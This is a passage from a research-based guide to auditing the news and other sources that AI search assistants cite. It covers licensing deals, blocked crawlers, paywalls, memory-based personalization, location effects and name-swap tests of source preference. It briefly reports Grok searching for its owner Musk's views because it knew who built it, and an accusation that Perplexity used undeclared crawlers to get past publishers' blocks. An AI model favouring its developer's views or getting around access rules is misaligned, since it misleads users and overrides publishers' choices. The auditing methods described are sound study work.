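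The same experiment found a similar shift for chief executives, but fame also mattered. Overall, the models rated Google's Sundar Pichai most positively, followed by OpenAI's Sam Altman and then Anthropic's less famous Dario Amodei. The experiment tested the models' attitudes, and an agent that rates its developer's chief executive highly won't necessarily search for that person's opinions.

Auditors should also look for effects in the opposite direction. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models how likely language models were to lead to human-level AI by 2035, and varied which company a post tagged. GPT-5.5's estimate did not change when the company was OpenAI, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was about 3.9% lower when the company was Google.

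### Telling relevance, fame and loyalty apart

Relevance, fame and loyalty predict different results:

| Test | If only relevance matters | If fame matters | If loyalty matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare equally relevant people | Similar rates | Higher rates for famous people | Higher rates for the developer's own people |
| Run other companies' models | Similar rates for Musk | Similar rates for Musk | Highest rate for Musk in Grok |
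| Swap names on the same text | No change | The more famous name gains | The developer's own person gains |
| Remove or replace the developer's identity | No change | No change | The advantage shrinks or moves to another company's people |

Real results will probably be mixed. Swapping names can also change how relevant a text is, because a forecast of Tesla's production is more informative coming from Musk than from a rival. The test should therefore use statements about which neither person has special knowledge.

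Grok's July searches for Musk's views fit loyalty to its developer best. xAI said that the model searched for his views because it knew who had built it. In Willison's test, asking what "one" should think instead of what "you" think led to different searches. But nobody compared Musk with equally relevant people or reported results for the same questions with Grok's identity removed, so it is unknown how much his fame contributed.

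Removing the identity may also not remove the loyalty, because a model can learn in training who built it. Familiarity can also produce a loyalty gap. If a company trains its model heavily on a site where the company's owner posts often, the model may name the owner more than other models do because it has seen that name more. Telling the model that a different company built it would help separate loyalty from familiarity. The owner's advantage should shrink if it depends on the model's supposed developer, but remain if it comes only from familiarity.

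## Licensing deals, blocked crawlers and paywalls as explanations

In a British test in late 2025, ChatGPT cited *The Guardian* more than any other news outlet. OpenAI pays *The Guardian* under a contract to use its journalism in ChatGPT, which may explain the citations. But *The Guardian* might have led without a contract, because its website is free to read and it covers most of the subjects people ask about.

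Powell and Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, ran the test for *AI's got news for you* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 100 news queries, sent these to four products and analysed more than 2,500 links. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, reports these shares of the links to news outlets:

| Product | Most-cited news outlet | Its share | BBC's share |
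|---|---|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | BBC | 41% | 41% |
| Perplexity | BBC | 31% | 31% |
| Gemini | *The Guardian* | 37% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | *The Guardian* | 27% | 0% |

On average, 34% of each product's news citations went to one outlet. The test was small, and Google produced an AI Overview, the summary above its search results, for only 61 of the queries.

An outlet could lead such a table for at least six reasons:

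- The AI company has a contract with the outlet and gives it more prominence.
- The outlet admits the company's crawlers while its rivals block them.
- Its articles are free to read.
- Other sites republish its articles, which gives the search tool more chances to find them.
- The company that runs the search tool also owns the outlet.
- Its pages answer the question best.

These explanations can overlap. OpenAI's 2023 deal with Axel Springer, the German company that owns *Welt*, *Bild*, Politico and Business Insider, also gave ChatGPT access to paywalled articles, according to *OpenAI Signs Publisher Axel Springer as ChatGPT News Provider* (2023). If the deal increased citations of Axel Springer's articles, that access alone may explain the increase.

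### Blocked crawlers

The BBC disallows AI companies' crawlers in its robots.txt file. At the time of the IPPR test, a publisher could opt out of Gemini without affecting its place in Google Search, but could not do the same for AI Overviews. The BBC received none of Gemini's news citations and 41% of those in AI Overviews. Google runs both products, so the difference in crawler rules is the most likely cause, although the products may also rank pages differently. OpenAI gave the same reason for the BBC's absence from ChatGPT in a statement quoted in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, saying that it respects the BBC's choice.

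The blocks may also help to explain *The Guardian*'s lead. It came first in the two products that never cited the BBC, but not in the two that did. According to IPPR's *Revealed* (2026), *The Guardian* appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers and 53% of Gemini's. Its contract with OpenAI cannot explain the figure for Gemini, which is a Google product.

Perplexity cited the BBC more than any other outlet even though the BBC blocks its crawler. The internet company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says that it respects robots.txt and that it has changed its agreements with the other companies whose crawlers it works with so that they respect the file too.

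The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University had found similar gaps in February 2025. Its researchers gave eight AI search products excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and link. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that blocked it. Perplexity's free version identified all ten excerpts from paywalled *National Geographic* articles, although the magazine blocked Perplexity's crawlers and had no deal with the company. An auditor can therefore learn from a robots.txt file what a publisher asked for, but not which pages the search tool can reach.

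Blocking also changes the mix of outlets available to a product. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, traced the robots.txt files of 8,082 news and media sites. For each of five AI products, 85% to 97% of the sites that blocked it by December 2025 had high ratings for factual reporting, and 75% to 92% were centrist or centre-left. The pool of sites still open to ChatGPT and Perplexity became less reliable on average and shifted to the right. Blocking is therefore unlikely to explain the left-leaning citations that several audits have found.

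### Paywalls and copies

A newspaper may lose its citation because of a paywall even though its reporting still appears in the answer. Bridgman and Owen (2026), in *AI News Audit*, tested this at McGill University in February 2026. They asked GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast about 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets, with web search switched on. When the questions named only the topic, 70% of answers for free outlets and 64% for paywalled ones included at least some of the distinctive reporting. With 240 and 320 answers in the two groups, chance alone could produce a gap of about eight points.

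The models could often find the same news on another site. In a check of the consumer products, Claude found facts that the *Toronto Star* had reported about a cancelled condo project but credited them to *Toronto Life*, which was free to read. Some models also cited paywalled URLs and reproduced long passages. Bridgman and Owen could not tell whether the search tools got past the paywall or found a stored copy.

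When asked the same general questions, the models linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of answers and named a Canadian source in the text of 28%. No model named the original article's publisher in more than 16% of its answers. When the question named the outlet and asked for sources, the models named it in 74% to 97% of answers, so the wording of a question can greatly change how often models credit an outlet.

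Bridgman and Owen also asked eight models about 2,267 Canadian news stories without web search. When an answer showed at least some knowledge of a story from before the model's training cutoff, it gave no source 92% of the time. Across all the answers, the models named some outlets as sources and recommended others for further reading:

| Outlet | Access | Times named as a source | Times recommended |
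|---|---|---|---|
| CBC News | Free | 238 | 1,972 |
| CTV News | Free | 26 | 1,149 |
| *The Globe and Mail* | Paywall | 93 | 1,206 |
| *Toronto Star* | Paywall | 10 | 133 |
| *Montreal Gazette* | Paywall | 1 | 3 |

Free broadcasters seem to have an advantage here. The models were not searching the web, so paywalls could not have stopped them from opening articles. Paywalls may have kept articles out of the training data, although the paywalled *Globe and Mail* still did better than CTV, which is free. The counts also mostly reflect two companies' models, since Grok supplied 95% of the named sources and Claude supplied 71% of the recommendations.

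Licensing deals cannot explain the CBC's lead, because no Canadian news organization had one comparable to those in the United States and Britain. The CBC, *The Globe and Mail* and the *Toronto Star* were all suing OpenAI.

When an agent cites a republished copy of an article, the wrong outlet can get the credit. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a *USA Today* article, although *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for three of ten *Texas Tribune* articles, even though Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. An audit that counts domains would credit these citations to the republishing sites unless the auditor traced each article to its original publisher.

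### Relevance, local news and official sources

A page that answers the question directly is more likely to be cited. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) analysed 90 days of answers in two markets and found that pages got more citations when their titles and paragraphs matched people's questions. But page properties explained little of the lasting difference in citations between pages. The search tool's own retrieval, which ranked pages differently from Google or Bing, explained much more.

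Relevance is hard to separate from other causes in the case of local news. *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (Waugh, 2026) reports a test by Searchable, which specializes in visibility in AI search and so has a commercial interest. Searchable tested five AI products with 30,000 prompts about 100 British towns and cities. ChatGPT cited national newspapers (18.8%) almost as much as local ones (21.2%). For council news, it went to council or government websites for 81.3% of questions and to local news for 0.9%. Police websites appeared in 95.9% of the answers about crime.

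The McGill audit also found many citations of official bodies, such as Statistics Canada and the Bank of Canada, though this was in the test without web search.

Official pages are often the most relevant source for what a council decided, but they are usually free to read, which may help them just as much. Licensing is unlikely to explain their lead over local newspapers, but it could give national newspapers an advantage over local ones. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* describes individual deals as out of reach for most local publishers.

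To test whether a product omits local journalism, an auditor should ask questions that a local newspaper article addresses, and check whether the search tool returned that article to the model. The auditor also has to exclude partisan sites made to look like local newspapers.

### Outlets and search tools with the same owner

Google owns YouTube and the search engine behind its AI products, so it could benefit from citing its own site. But many YouTube links in Gemini's answers would not be enough to show favouritism, because Amani and colleagues found YouTube prominent in the results that ChatGPT and Grok received, and Google owns neither of those products. A better test would be to send the same questions to Google's products and their rivals, and compare YouTube's share of citations with that of other video sites.

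Even if YouTube were cited more often in Google's products, the cause could be either the search ranking or the model. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, reports that Gemini's developer interface, unlike OpenAI's, gives no separate list of search results. An outsider therefore cannot see which pages the search returned but Gemini did not cite.

A company that owns a search engine can also have better access to publishers for its AI product. Microsoft's Copilot uses the same crawler as Bing, so a publisher that blocks the crawler also disappears from Bing's search results. None of the 20 publishers in the Tow Center's study blocked it. Copilot still declined more questions than it answered, so access alone did not ensure that it could find the articles.

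### Licensing deals

By June 2026, OpenAI had deals with about 35 publishers, according to Digital Content Next's *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (2026). The largest reported deal, with News Corp, is worth an estimated $250 million over five years.

A deal does not guarantee citations. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a deal with OpenAI, and gave no link for that one. But *Time*, which had deals with both OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers whose excerpts the products identified most accurately. The researchers tried each excerpt once per product, and tested whether the products could find a publisher's articles, not whether the products preferred them.

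The best evidence that deals matter comes from Germany. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared more than 24,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT's website and OpenAI's developer interface. *Welt* and *Bild* received about 13% of all references on the website, The Decoder reports, but only 2% through the developer interface. The think tank Agora compared five AI products in a study that the PR agency Fink & Fuchs summarizes in *The new gatekeepers*. ChatGPT cited *Welt* more than the nine other outlets in its top ten combined, while the other four products most often cited free public broadcasters.

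If *Welt* led because its reporting was the most relevant, the other products should have cited it heavily too. The contract is a plausible cause, but ChatGPT may also have been able to read Axel Springer articles that the others could not. The gap between the website and the developer interface is weaker evidence for the contract's influence, because Gemini's two versions also differ. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, the developer version of Gemini showed many more social media and community sources than the consumer version.

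The largest comparison, OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026), covers 129.3 million citations from June 2026. Both companies have an interest in the subject, since OtterlyAI sells tools for monitoring AI search and PressRanger sells public relations software. Cited pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal had 48% more ChatGPT citations on average than cited pages from unlicensed news publishers. But the same publishers had a 46% advantage across all seven products combined, so much of their ChatGPT advantage may reflect general popularity.

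The results for publishers that had signed only with OpenAI are more informative. On ChatGPT, their cited pages averaged 112% more citations than those of unlicensed publishers, compared with 45% more on the other products. The ratio of licensed to unlicensed citations was therefore about 46% higher on ChatGPT (2.12 / 1.45). Google's and Perplexity's licensees had no clear advantage on those companies' own products. The averages leave out pages that no product cited. OtterlyAI and PressRanger describe their findings as association, not causation.

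A licensing deal can also affect how a product displays an outlet. The online post *OpenAI looking to incorporate adtech into ChatGPT* quotes an Adweek report on a leaked OpenAI pitch that offered partners "priority placement". The pitch is evidence of what OpenAI offered, but not of how ChatGPT ranks sources. *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* (Buttle, 2025) attributes licensed publishers' extra clicks partly to large feature boxes in some ChatGPT answers. A citation count would not distinguish links in these boxes from other links.

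### Measuring the effect of a contract

All these comparisons of licensed and unlicensed outlets were made after the deals, and AI companies do not choose their partners at random. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* found that seven of the ten most-cited news domains in its data from ChatGPT and Google's products belonged to OpenAI partners. OpenAI may have signed these publishers because they were already prominent. BuzzStream, which sells public relations software, also warned against treating the correlation as causation.

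To estimate a contract's effect, an auditor needs citations from before and after the deal, both for the licensed outlet and for similar outlets that signed none. Economists call this comparison *difference-in-differences*:

effect of the deal = (change in the licensed outlet's citation rate) − (change in the matched outlets' citation rate)

Suppose a newspaper's citation rate, the share of answers that cite it, rises from 10% to 16% after it signs with OpenAI, while the rate for similar newspapers without a deal rises from 8% to 12%. The estimated effect of the deal is 6 − 4, or two percentage points.

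The matched outlets matter because citations can change for all outlets at once. Crowe (2026) reports in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by up to 90% while their Google rankings stayed stable. If a newspaper had signed a deal just before such a drop, a simple before-and-after comparison could have suggested that the deal reduced its citations.

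Zhou and colleagues compared 2,309 sites that blocked Perplexity's crawler with 5,427 that never did. Traffic from Perplexity had followed similar trends in both groups before the blocks, which makes the comparison more credible. Blocking reduced a site's traffic from Perplexity by 46% to 48%. The data are commercial estimates of visits, so they do not measure how much citations fell. No published study appears to have made a similar comparison for licensing deals.

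*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) applies the same method to publishers' total traffic. Publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly visits within six weeks, according to PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers cost news publishers 7% of traffic*.

To test the effect of a licensing deal, the auditor should match outlets with and without one on size, language, subjects, paywall, crawler rules and earlier citation trends, and ask the same questions throughout. Running the questions on a rival's product would help rule out other causes, such as breaking a major story, which should raise an outlet's citations there too. If the deal opened a paywall, the auditor should also compare the outlet with others that opened theirs without a deal.

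The matched outlets may lose citations to the licensed one, which would make the deal's effect look too large. Zhou and colleagues found that when sites blocked Perplexity, the traffic moved mainly to other sites of similar size, which an auditor would likely choose as matches. The auditor could check for this by adding comparison outlets that rarely compete with the licensed one for the same questions.

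An auditor can't compare ChatGPT search's citations of Axel Springer before and after its deal with OpenAI, because the deal was signed in December 2023 and the product launched only in the autumn of 2024. Foundation Marketing lists more recent agreements, from September 2026, between OpenAI and two Indian publishers, BCCL and the Indian Express Group. An auditor could make the comparison for these publishers if someone had saved ChatGPT's answers to a fixed set of Indian news questions before then.

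## Testing whether the sources change with the user

Two people who ask an AI assistant the same question may see different sources because the assistant has different information about them. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. Audits with paired Google accounts found little personalization beyond location. However, those accounts differed mainly in basic details, past searches and clicks, whereas a ChatGPT user may have told the assistant outright which party they support or which newspapers they distrust.

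CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (April 2026) noted that no study had directly tested how features such as memory affect the news sources that chatbots present. Tests from 2026 have found effects ranging from almost none to large, depending on how the researchers described the user and what they measured.

### Three kinds of sock puppet

The simplest AI sock puppet is a *description in the prompt*, a few sentences about an invented user that the auditor adds to the system prompt or the question. The auditor then knows exactly what information the model has about the user, and can send thousands of questions through a developer interface. But this method doesn't test how a product turns months of conversation into a profile. It also gives the model the description with every question, whereas OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for personal context only when that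 is likely to improve the answer.

An *account with a history* tests that process too. The auditor opens a new account and uses it as a certain kind of person might, by browsing, searching or chatting. The product may not pick up the intended trait, so an auditor who doesn't check its memory could easily end up testing a blank account. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tried to give political opinions to new ChatGPT accounts that used GPT-4o. They repeated short statements on subjects such as abortion and gun rights up to ten times, but ChatGPT saved none of them. ChatGPT stored a view for the Democratic account after eight messages discussing abortion, then saved the account's support for gun control at the first mention. It saved nothing from 11 messages in favour of gun rights on the Republican account.

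Software can do some of this testing. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes sock puppets controlled by a language model. The model receives an age, gender, race, education, home city and one of nine political types from the Pew Research Center. These sock puppets could chat with an assistant for weeks, although a model playing a "Populist Right" voter may produce a caricature.

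Auditors can also use a *memory they set themselves*, either in a product's settings or in an agent they run. They know its wording, and it reaches the model in much the same form as a real memory. But real users rarely write their own. CJR describes a study of 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users, in which the system had created 96% without an explicit instruction. The memories ChatGPT stores about a person may look quite different from an auditor's one clear sentence.

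### Small effects from profiles and browsing history

In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026) put descriptions of users in the system prompt. In May 2026 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with web search, where political parties stood on subjects such as economic regulation. They wrote 33 question templates and used each one for five American and eight Japanese parties. They asked each question as three invented users: a neutral one who knew nothing about politics, a well-informed progressive and a well-informed conservative. This produced 3,861 answers across the three products.

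The team wanted to know how easily a propagandist could get material into the answers, so they graded publishers by how hard it is to place something on their sites. Social media and self-published sites have a *low* barrier, news media and companies a *medium* one, and universities and government bodies a *high* one. They called the party's own website a *primary* source and a rival party's site an *opponent* source.

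The team used Cramér's V to measure how strongly the mix of grades depended on each factor. Cramér's V is 0 when two variables are unrelated and 1 when one completely determines the other.

| What differed | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| The product | 0.328 | 0.250 |
| Whether the question was about a ruling or an opposition party | 0.361 | 0.161 |
| The user's profile | 0.020 | 0.019 |

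The profile made almost no difference. On American questions, a match between the user's politics and those of the party in question had a slight effect for Gemini (V = 0.09) and Claude (V = 0.10), but no statistically significant effect for GPT-5.

This result is weak evidence about political slant, because the grades describe the kind of publisher and not its politics. Fox News and MSNBC both have a medium barrier, so V would still have been zero if every conservative had received Fox News and every progressive MSNBC. The questions also gave little reason to personalize sources, since a party's own website is an obvious source for its position whoever is asking.

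Mochizuki and colleagues also looked for where the differences between parties arose. In the United States, the Republican Party's own sites received only 0.9% of Claude's and Gemini's citations on questions about that party, compared with about 20% for the four opposition parties. The companies don't disclose their search engines, so the team used the top ten results from Brave Search as a stand-in. For Claude and Gemini, those results also contained few Republican Party pages, which suggests that the models had few to choose from. The team suspects that the models' queries failed to bring up those pages.

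The evidence for this explanation is strongest for Claude, whose search results matched Brave's when Willison compared them in 2025. It is much weaker for GPT-5. The share of party websites among its citations differed from the share in Brave's results by 22 to 50 percentage points on average, depending on the country and type of party. OpenAI's search tool may return different pages from Brave, or GPT-5 may choose differently among similar pages.

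A test with a real browsing history also found only small differences. For *AI and Elections* (2026), the American nonprofit States United collected 402 answers in January and February 2026 to voters' questions, such as how to register in Arizona. It used ChatGPT without logging in, Google's AI Overviews in an incognito window, and AI Overviews from a Google account with a history of browsing content that questioned recent election results. That account supplied 79 of the answers.

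Around 2 February, Google began replacing written summaries with lists of links in response to election questions. All 79 answers the election-sceptic account received were lists, so the researchers could compare them only with the lists from the incognito window.

| Average links per answer | Election-sceptic account | Incognito window |
|---|---|---|
| State government | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Nonprofits that the researchers considered trustworthy | 3.4 | 4.5 |
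| "Mixed and unreliable" sources, including YouTube and Reddit | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The format affected the answers much more than the account did. The average number of links in the incognito window rose from 3.7 in the summaries to 9.6 in the lists, while the share of answers that recommended the state's official election site fell from 55.6% to zero.

States United warns that it cannot cleanly separate personalization from the change of format in its data. The comparison is uncertain even when both answers are lists, because Google was still switching between formats and the researchers had no second election-sceptic account for measuring how much the links varied by chance. The questions were also mostly practical, and an account's politics might matter more for a question about whether the last election was fair.

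### When a stored memory changes the citations

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* found that a single sentence stored in memory clearly affected the political leaning of the outlets that models cited. In October 2026, six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, answered five questions about the US midterm elections. For each question, the search tool always returned the same ten articles: three from left-leaning outlets, three from centrist ones, three from right-leaning ones, and one that promoted a false claim or conspiracy theory. Each model answered each question ten times without a memory and ten times with each of nine memories, for 3,000 answers in total.

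A memory that the user liked to read a certain outlet had the largest effect, raising the outlet's chance of being among the first three citations by 33 to 39 percentage points. With GPT-6 Luna and a right-leaning outlet, the chance rose from 8% to 58%. Many users would welcome this, since they had said they like the outlet.

A user's party had a smaller effect. The memory "The user identifies as a Republican" moved the first three citations to the right, by about as much as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. The matching memory for a Democrat had no significant effect compared with no memory, perhaps because the citations already leaned left. Memories that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker also had no significant effect, although these are among the most Democratic and most Republican occupations in the United States. A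 placebo memory about a houseplant had no detectable effect.

Another memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It moved citations to the political right and raised the share of answers that cited the false or conspiratorial article by 6.3 percentage points. Most of that increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited the article in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The OpenAI models never cited it. Because the memory combined two traits, the experiment can't show whether the distrust or the theory was responsible. A model might cite a conspiratorial article because it bears on the user's theory.

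These findings are compatible with those of Mochizuki and colleagues. The election questions were more open, and the analysis measured the outlets' leanings, which the grading by publisher type ignored. The analysis also compared answers based on the same articles in the same order, which removed much of the chance variation. However, fixed search results show only how a memory affects the choice among pages. In a commercial product, the memory could have a larger effect if it also changed the queries, or a smaller one if it were one of hundreds.

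### Location and language

Location also changes the sources, and it can do so without the auditor noticing. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *Location, Location, Generation*, sent 300 consumer questions to developer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini from different places and collected 31,200 answers. They sent every request twice and calculated

location effect = (overlap between identical requests) − (overlap between requests from different places)

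The researchers varied both the location a developer can declare in the request and the network location, which a service can infer from the IP address. They measured overlap as the Jaccard index of the cited domains, and an effect of zero means that location made no difference beyond chance.

| What differed | "Near me" questions | Other questions whose answer depends on place | Questions unrelated to place |
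|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: declared US city | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT: declared country | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT: network country | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gemini: network country | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.23 |

Gemini cited different sources depending on the network's country, even for questions such as which robot vacuum is best. An auditor who rents a server in London is therefore testing what Gemini cites to British users, even if the sock puppet is supposed to be somewhere else. The network's country did not affect the sources cited by ChatGPT's developer version, but the consumer app may behave differently, because OpenAI states that ChatGPT uses the IP address to estimate a user's general location.

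Chen and Koudas also separated two ways a declared location affected which sources ChatGPT used. Sometimes the model wrote the place into its queries. When neither of two queries named a place, the sources still differed by 0.17, so the search tool must also have been adjusting the results. When both named the place, the difference rose to 0.37.

The user's language affects how many sources an answer has. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews three questions about mental health in seven languages in June and July 2026. Answers in English had 12.3 sources on average, compared with 9.2 in the other languages. ChatGPT averaged 17.5 in English but only 4.3 in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, and a third of its Twi answers had none. Perplexity gave between 8.6 and 10.2 in every language.

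Whether the sources suited the user's language depended partly on how the researchers counted them. Only 11.3% of citations for Spanish questions went to the national domains of Spanish-speaking countries, but the share rose to 46.2% when the researchers included Spanish-language pages elsewhere, such as those on MedlinePlus, an American government health site. Three questions are too few to generalize from, and a translated question is never exactly equivalent to the original. There may also be fewer suitable pages in Twi, so a short list of sources is not necessarily the product's fault.

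### Different answers from the same sources

There is stronger evidence that a user's politics affects a model's answers than that it affects the model's sources. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. The models' answers shifted toward the politics given in a short biography of the user, whether liberal or conservative. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than race, gender, age or education.

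The researchers wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms switched the side the model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed models.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu found a similar pattern in ChatGPT accounts with political memories. Answers to the Republican account mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic account mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. Their result is weaker evidence than the larger experiment because they asked only eight questions per persona.

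An answer can change with the user even when its sources don't, because the model writes the answer after receiving the pages. Suppose a conservative and a progressive both ask about raising the minimum wage, and the agent cites the same government report to each. It could tell one about the job losses projected in the report and the other about the projected number of families leaving poverty. Counting citations would not reveal this difference.

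The tests also asked different kinds of questions. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked models to take positions on policy, where a model can easily agree with the user. Mochizuki and colleagues asked what a party's position was, which doesn't depend on the user's opinion. To find out whether slanted answers come with slanted sources, an auditor should score the answers and the sources in the same runs. If only the answers shift, the cause is how the model uses the pages. If both shift, repeating the test with fixed search results would show whether the model's choice among pages contributes.

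### Designing a fair comparison

Chance alone can change most of an assistant's sources. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, repeated identical Swiss consumer questions within 24 hours. The average Jaccard index between two sets of sources was 0.23 for ChatGPT, 0.28 for Perplexity and 0.51 for Gemini. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found nearly the reverse for the last two, with about 0.50 for Perplexity and 0.30 for Gemini. Auditors therefore have to measure noise on their own questions rather than rely on a figure from another study.

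Twin accounts provide that measurement. To test the effect of party, an auditor could create two identical Republican accounts and two identical Democratic ones, and then calculate

effect of party = (average overlap between twins) − (average overlap between Republican and Democratic accounts)

If the overlap is 0.35 between the twins and 0.31 between the Republican and Democratic accounts, party lowers the overlap by only 0.04, even though 0.31 looks low on its own. Overlap doesn't show the direction of a change, so the auditor should also compare the leaning scores of the cited outlets.

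The auditor should submit each question from all four accounts at the same moment and from the same network location. If the company changes the product during the test, as Google did in the States United study, the change should affect every account alike. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) recommends repeating each query at least twice on every occasion to measure the noise. Detecting small effects requires far more repeats.

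The accounts should differ in only one trait. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates two traits that are easy to confuse by testing users who state a political identity, an opinion, both or neither. The same design would show whether distrust of the media or interest in a conspiracy theory makes a model cite conspiratorial articles. A placebo memory, like the one about the houseplant, tests whether having any memory at all changes the sources.

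ChatGPT may remember the test questions, which would change the account being tested. Temporary chats avoid this because, according to OpenAI, they can use an account's existing memories but never create or update any. The user can also choose an unpersonalized temporary chat, which ignores existing memories and custom instructions and so provides a control within the same account.

### Short profiles and long-term users

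A null result from a short profile shows that a particular description had little effect on particular questions, but the product may still treat long-term users differently from one another. In the case of the professor and the broker, one weak clue about a user's politics had no significant effect. An account with years of conversations may contain hundreds of consistent clues, or so much about cooking and work that politics rarely comes up.

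The best comparison of short profiles with real accounts is *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), in which 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users put the same prompts to their own accounts. The answers varied much more than those the same models gave through developer interfaces without any information about a user. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without user information and 35% of the time in real accounts.

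Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce this variety with three kinds of simulated user. They gave the models randomly chosen past conversations, past conversations relevant to the question, or a short profile. The profiles tended to produce more varied recommendations than either set of conversations or the real accounts, so a short profile can exaggerate personalization as well as miss it. The study measured recommendations, not citations, and used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have replaced. Some of the variety may also have come from differences between the consumer apps and the developer interfaces.

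To learn about long-term users' sources, auditors will probably have to recruit some. Each volunteer could ask a fixed set of questions at the same time in one personalized temporary chat and two unpersonalized ones:

effect of memory = (overlap between the two unpersonalized chats) − (average overlap between the personalized chat and each unpersonalized one)

All three chats would come from the same account and location, so a positive result across many volunteers would suggest that the memories and instructions stored in their accounts affect the sources. Without reading those memories, the auditor could ask volunteers about their politics and check whether the sources shift toward their views. People who agree to take part may have less sensitive histories than those who refuse. The auditor also wouldn't know which part of a volunteer's history caused the change.

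## Changing the named outlet while the text stays the same

An agent may cite Reuters more often than a little-known website because of the reporting or because of the name. To separate the two, researchers put different outlets' names on the same text and check whether the model's choice changes with the name. If it does, the model has a *source preference*, a tendency to choose information because of who published it.

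Earlier research focused on the text. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The models relied heavily on how relevant a page was to the question and largely ignored features that matter to human readers, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

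### The four runs of a label swap

Suppose an auditor wants to compare outlets A and B using two short articles, X and Y, about the same event. A single run proves little, because the model may simply like article X better or pick whichever article comes first. Order can matter a great deal. In an experiment in *What Drives AI Citations?*, GPT-5.4 nano cited the same page in 60% of its answers when the page came first in a list of eight, and in 43% when it came last. The auditor therefore assigns the names both ways, each in both orders:

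| First article | Second article | Choice if the model prefers text X | Choice if it picks the first article | Choice if it prefers outlet A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, from A | Y, from B | A | A | A |
| Y, from B | X, from A | A | B | A |
| X, from B | Y, from A | B | B | A |
| Y, from A | X, from B | B | A | A |

A model that follows the text or the order chooses each outlet twice, while one that follows the name chooses outlet A all four times. The auditor repeats this with many articles and every pair of outlets, then ranks the outlets by

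preference percentage = comparisons the outlet won / comparisons it took part in

If names made no difference, every outlet would score about 50%.

Khan, Amani and colleagues ran tests of this kind on twelve models for *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (February 2026). Their main news set had 20 left-leaning, 20 centrist and 20 right-leaning outlets, giving 1,770 possible pairs. ChatGPT wrote pairs of short articles on subjects such as a Macklemore concert in Chicago cut short by rain. The prompt told each model to act as a news editor and choose which article to publish, based on journalistic standards.

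The team also tested 50 academic journals and conferences and 70 online retailers. For the academic test, ChatGPT paraphrased each paper's title and abstract twice, and the model chose one version for a university reading list. Both versions were paraphrases because models often favour machine-written text. The retailers all offered the same product at the same price, with the same description.

### Stated and revealed preferences

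Khan and colleagues also asked the models which of two sources was better, without showing them any articles, papers or products. These answers are a model's *stated* preferences, and its choices between labelled items are its *revealed* preferences. The table gives the standard deviation of the preference percentages for five of the models. It would be 0 if every source won half its comparisons, and about 29 if the sources had a strict ranking and the higher-ranked one always won.

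| Model | News outlets (stated / revealed) | Journals and conferences (stated / revealed) | Retailers (stated / revealed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 / 18.1 | 29.5 / 13.7 | 27.9 / 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 / 19.6 | 29.3 / 14.7 | 28.1 / 20.2 |
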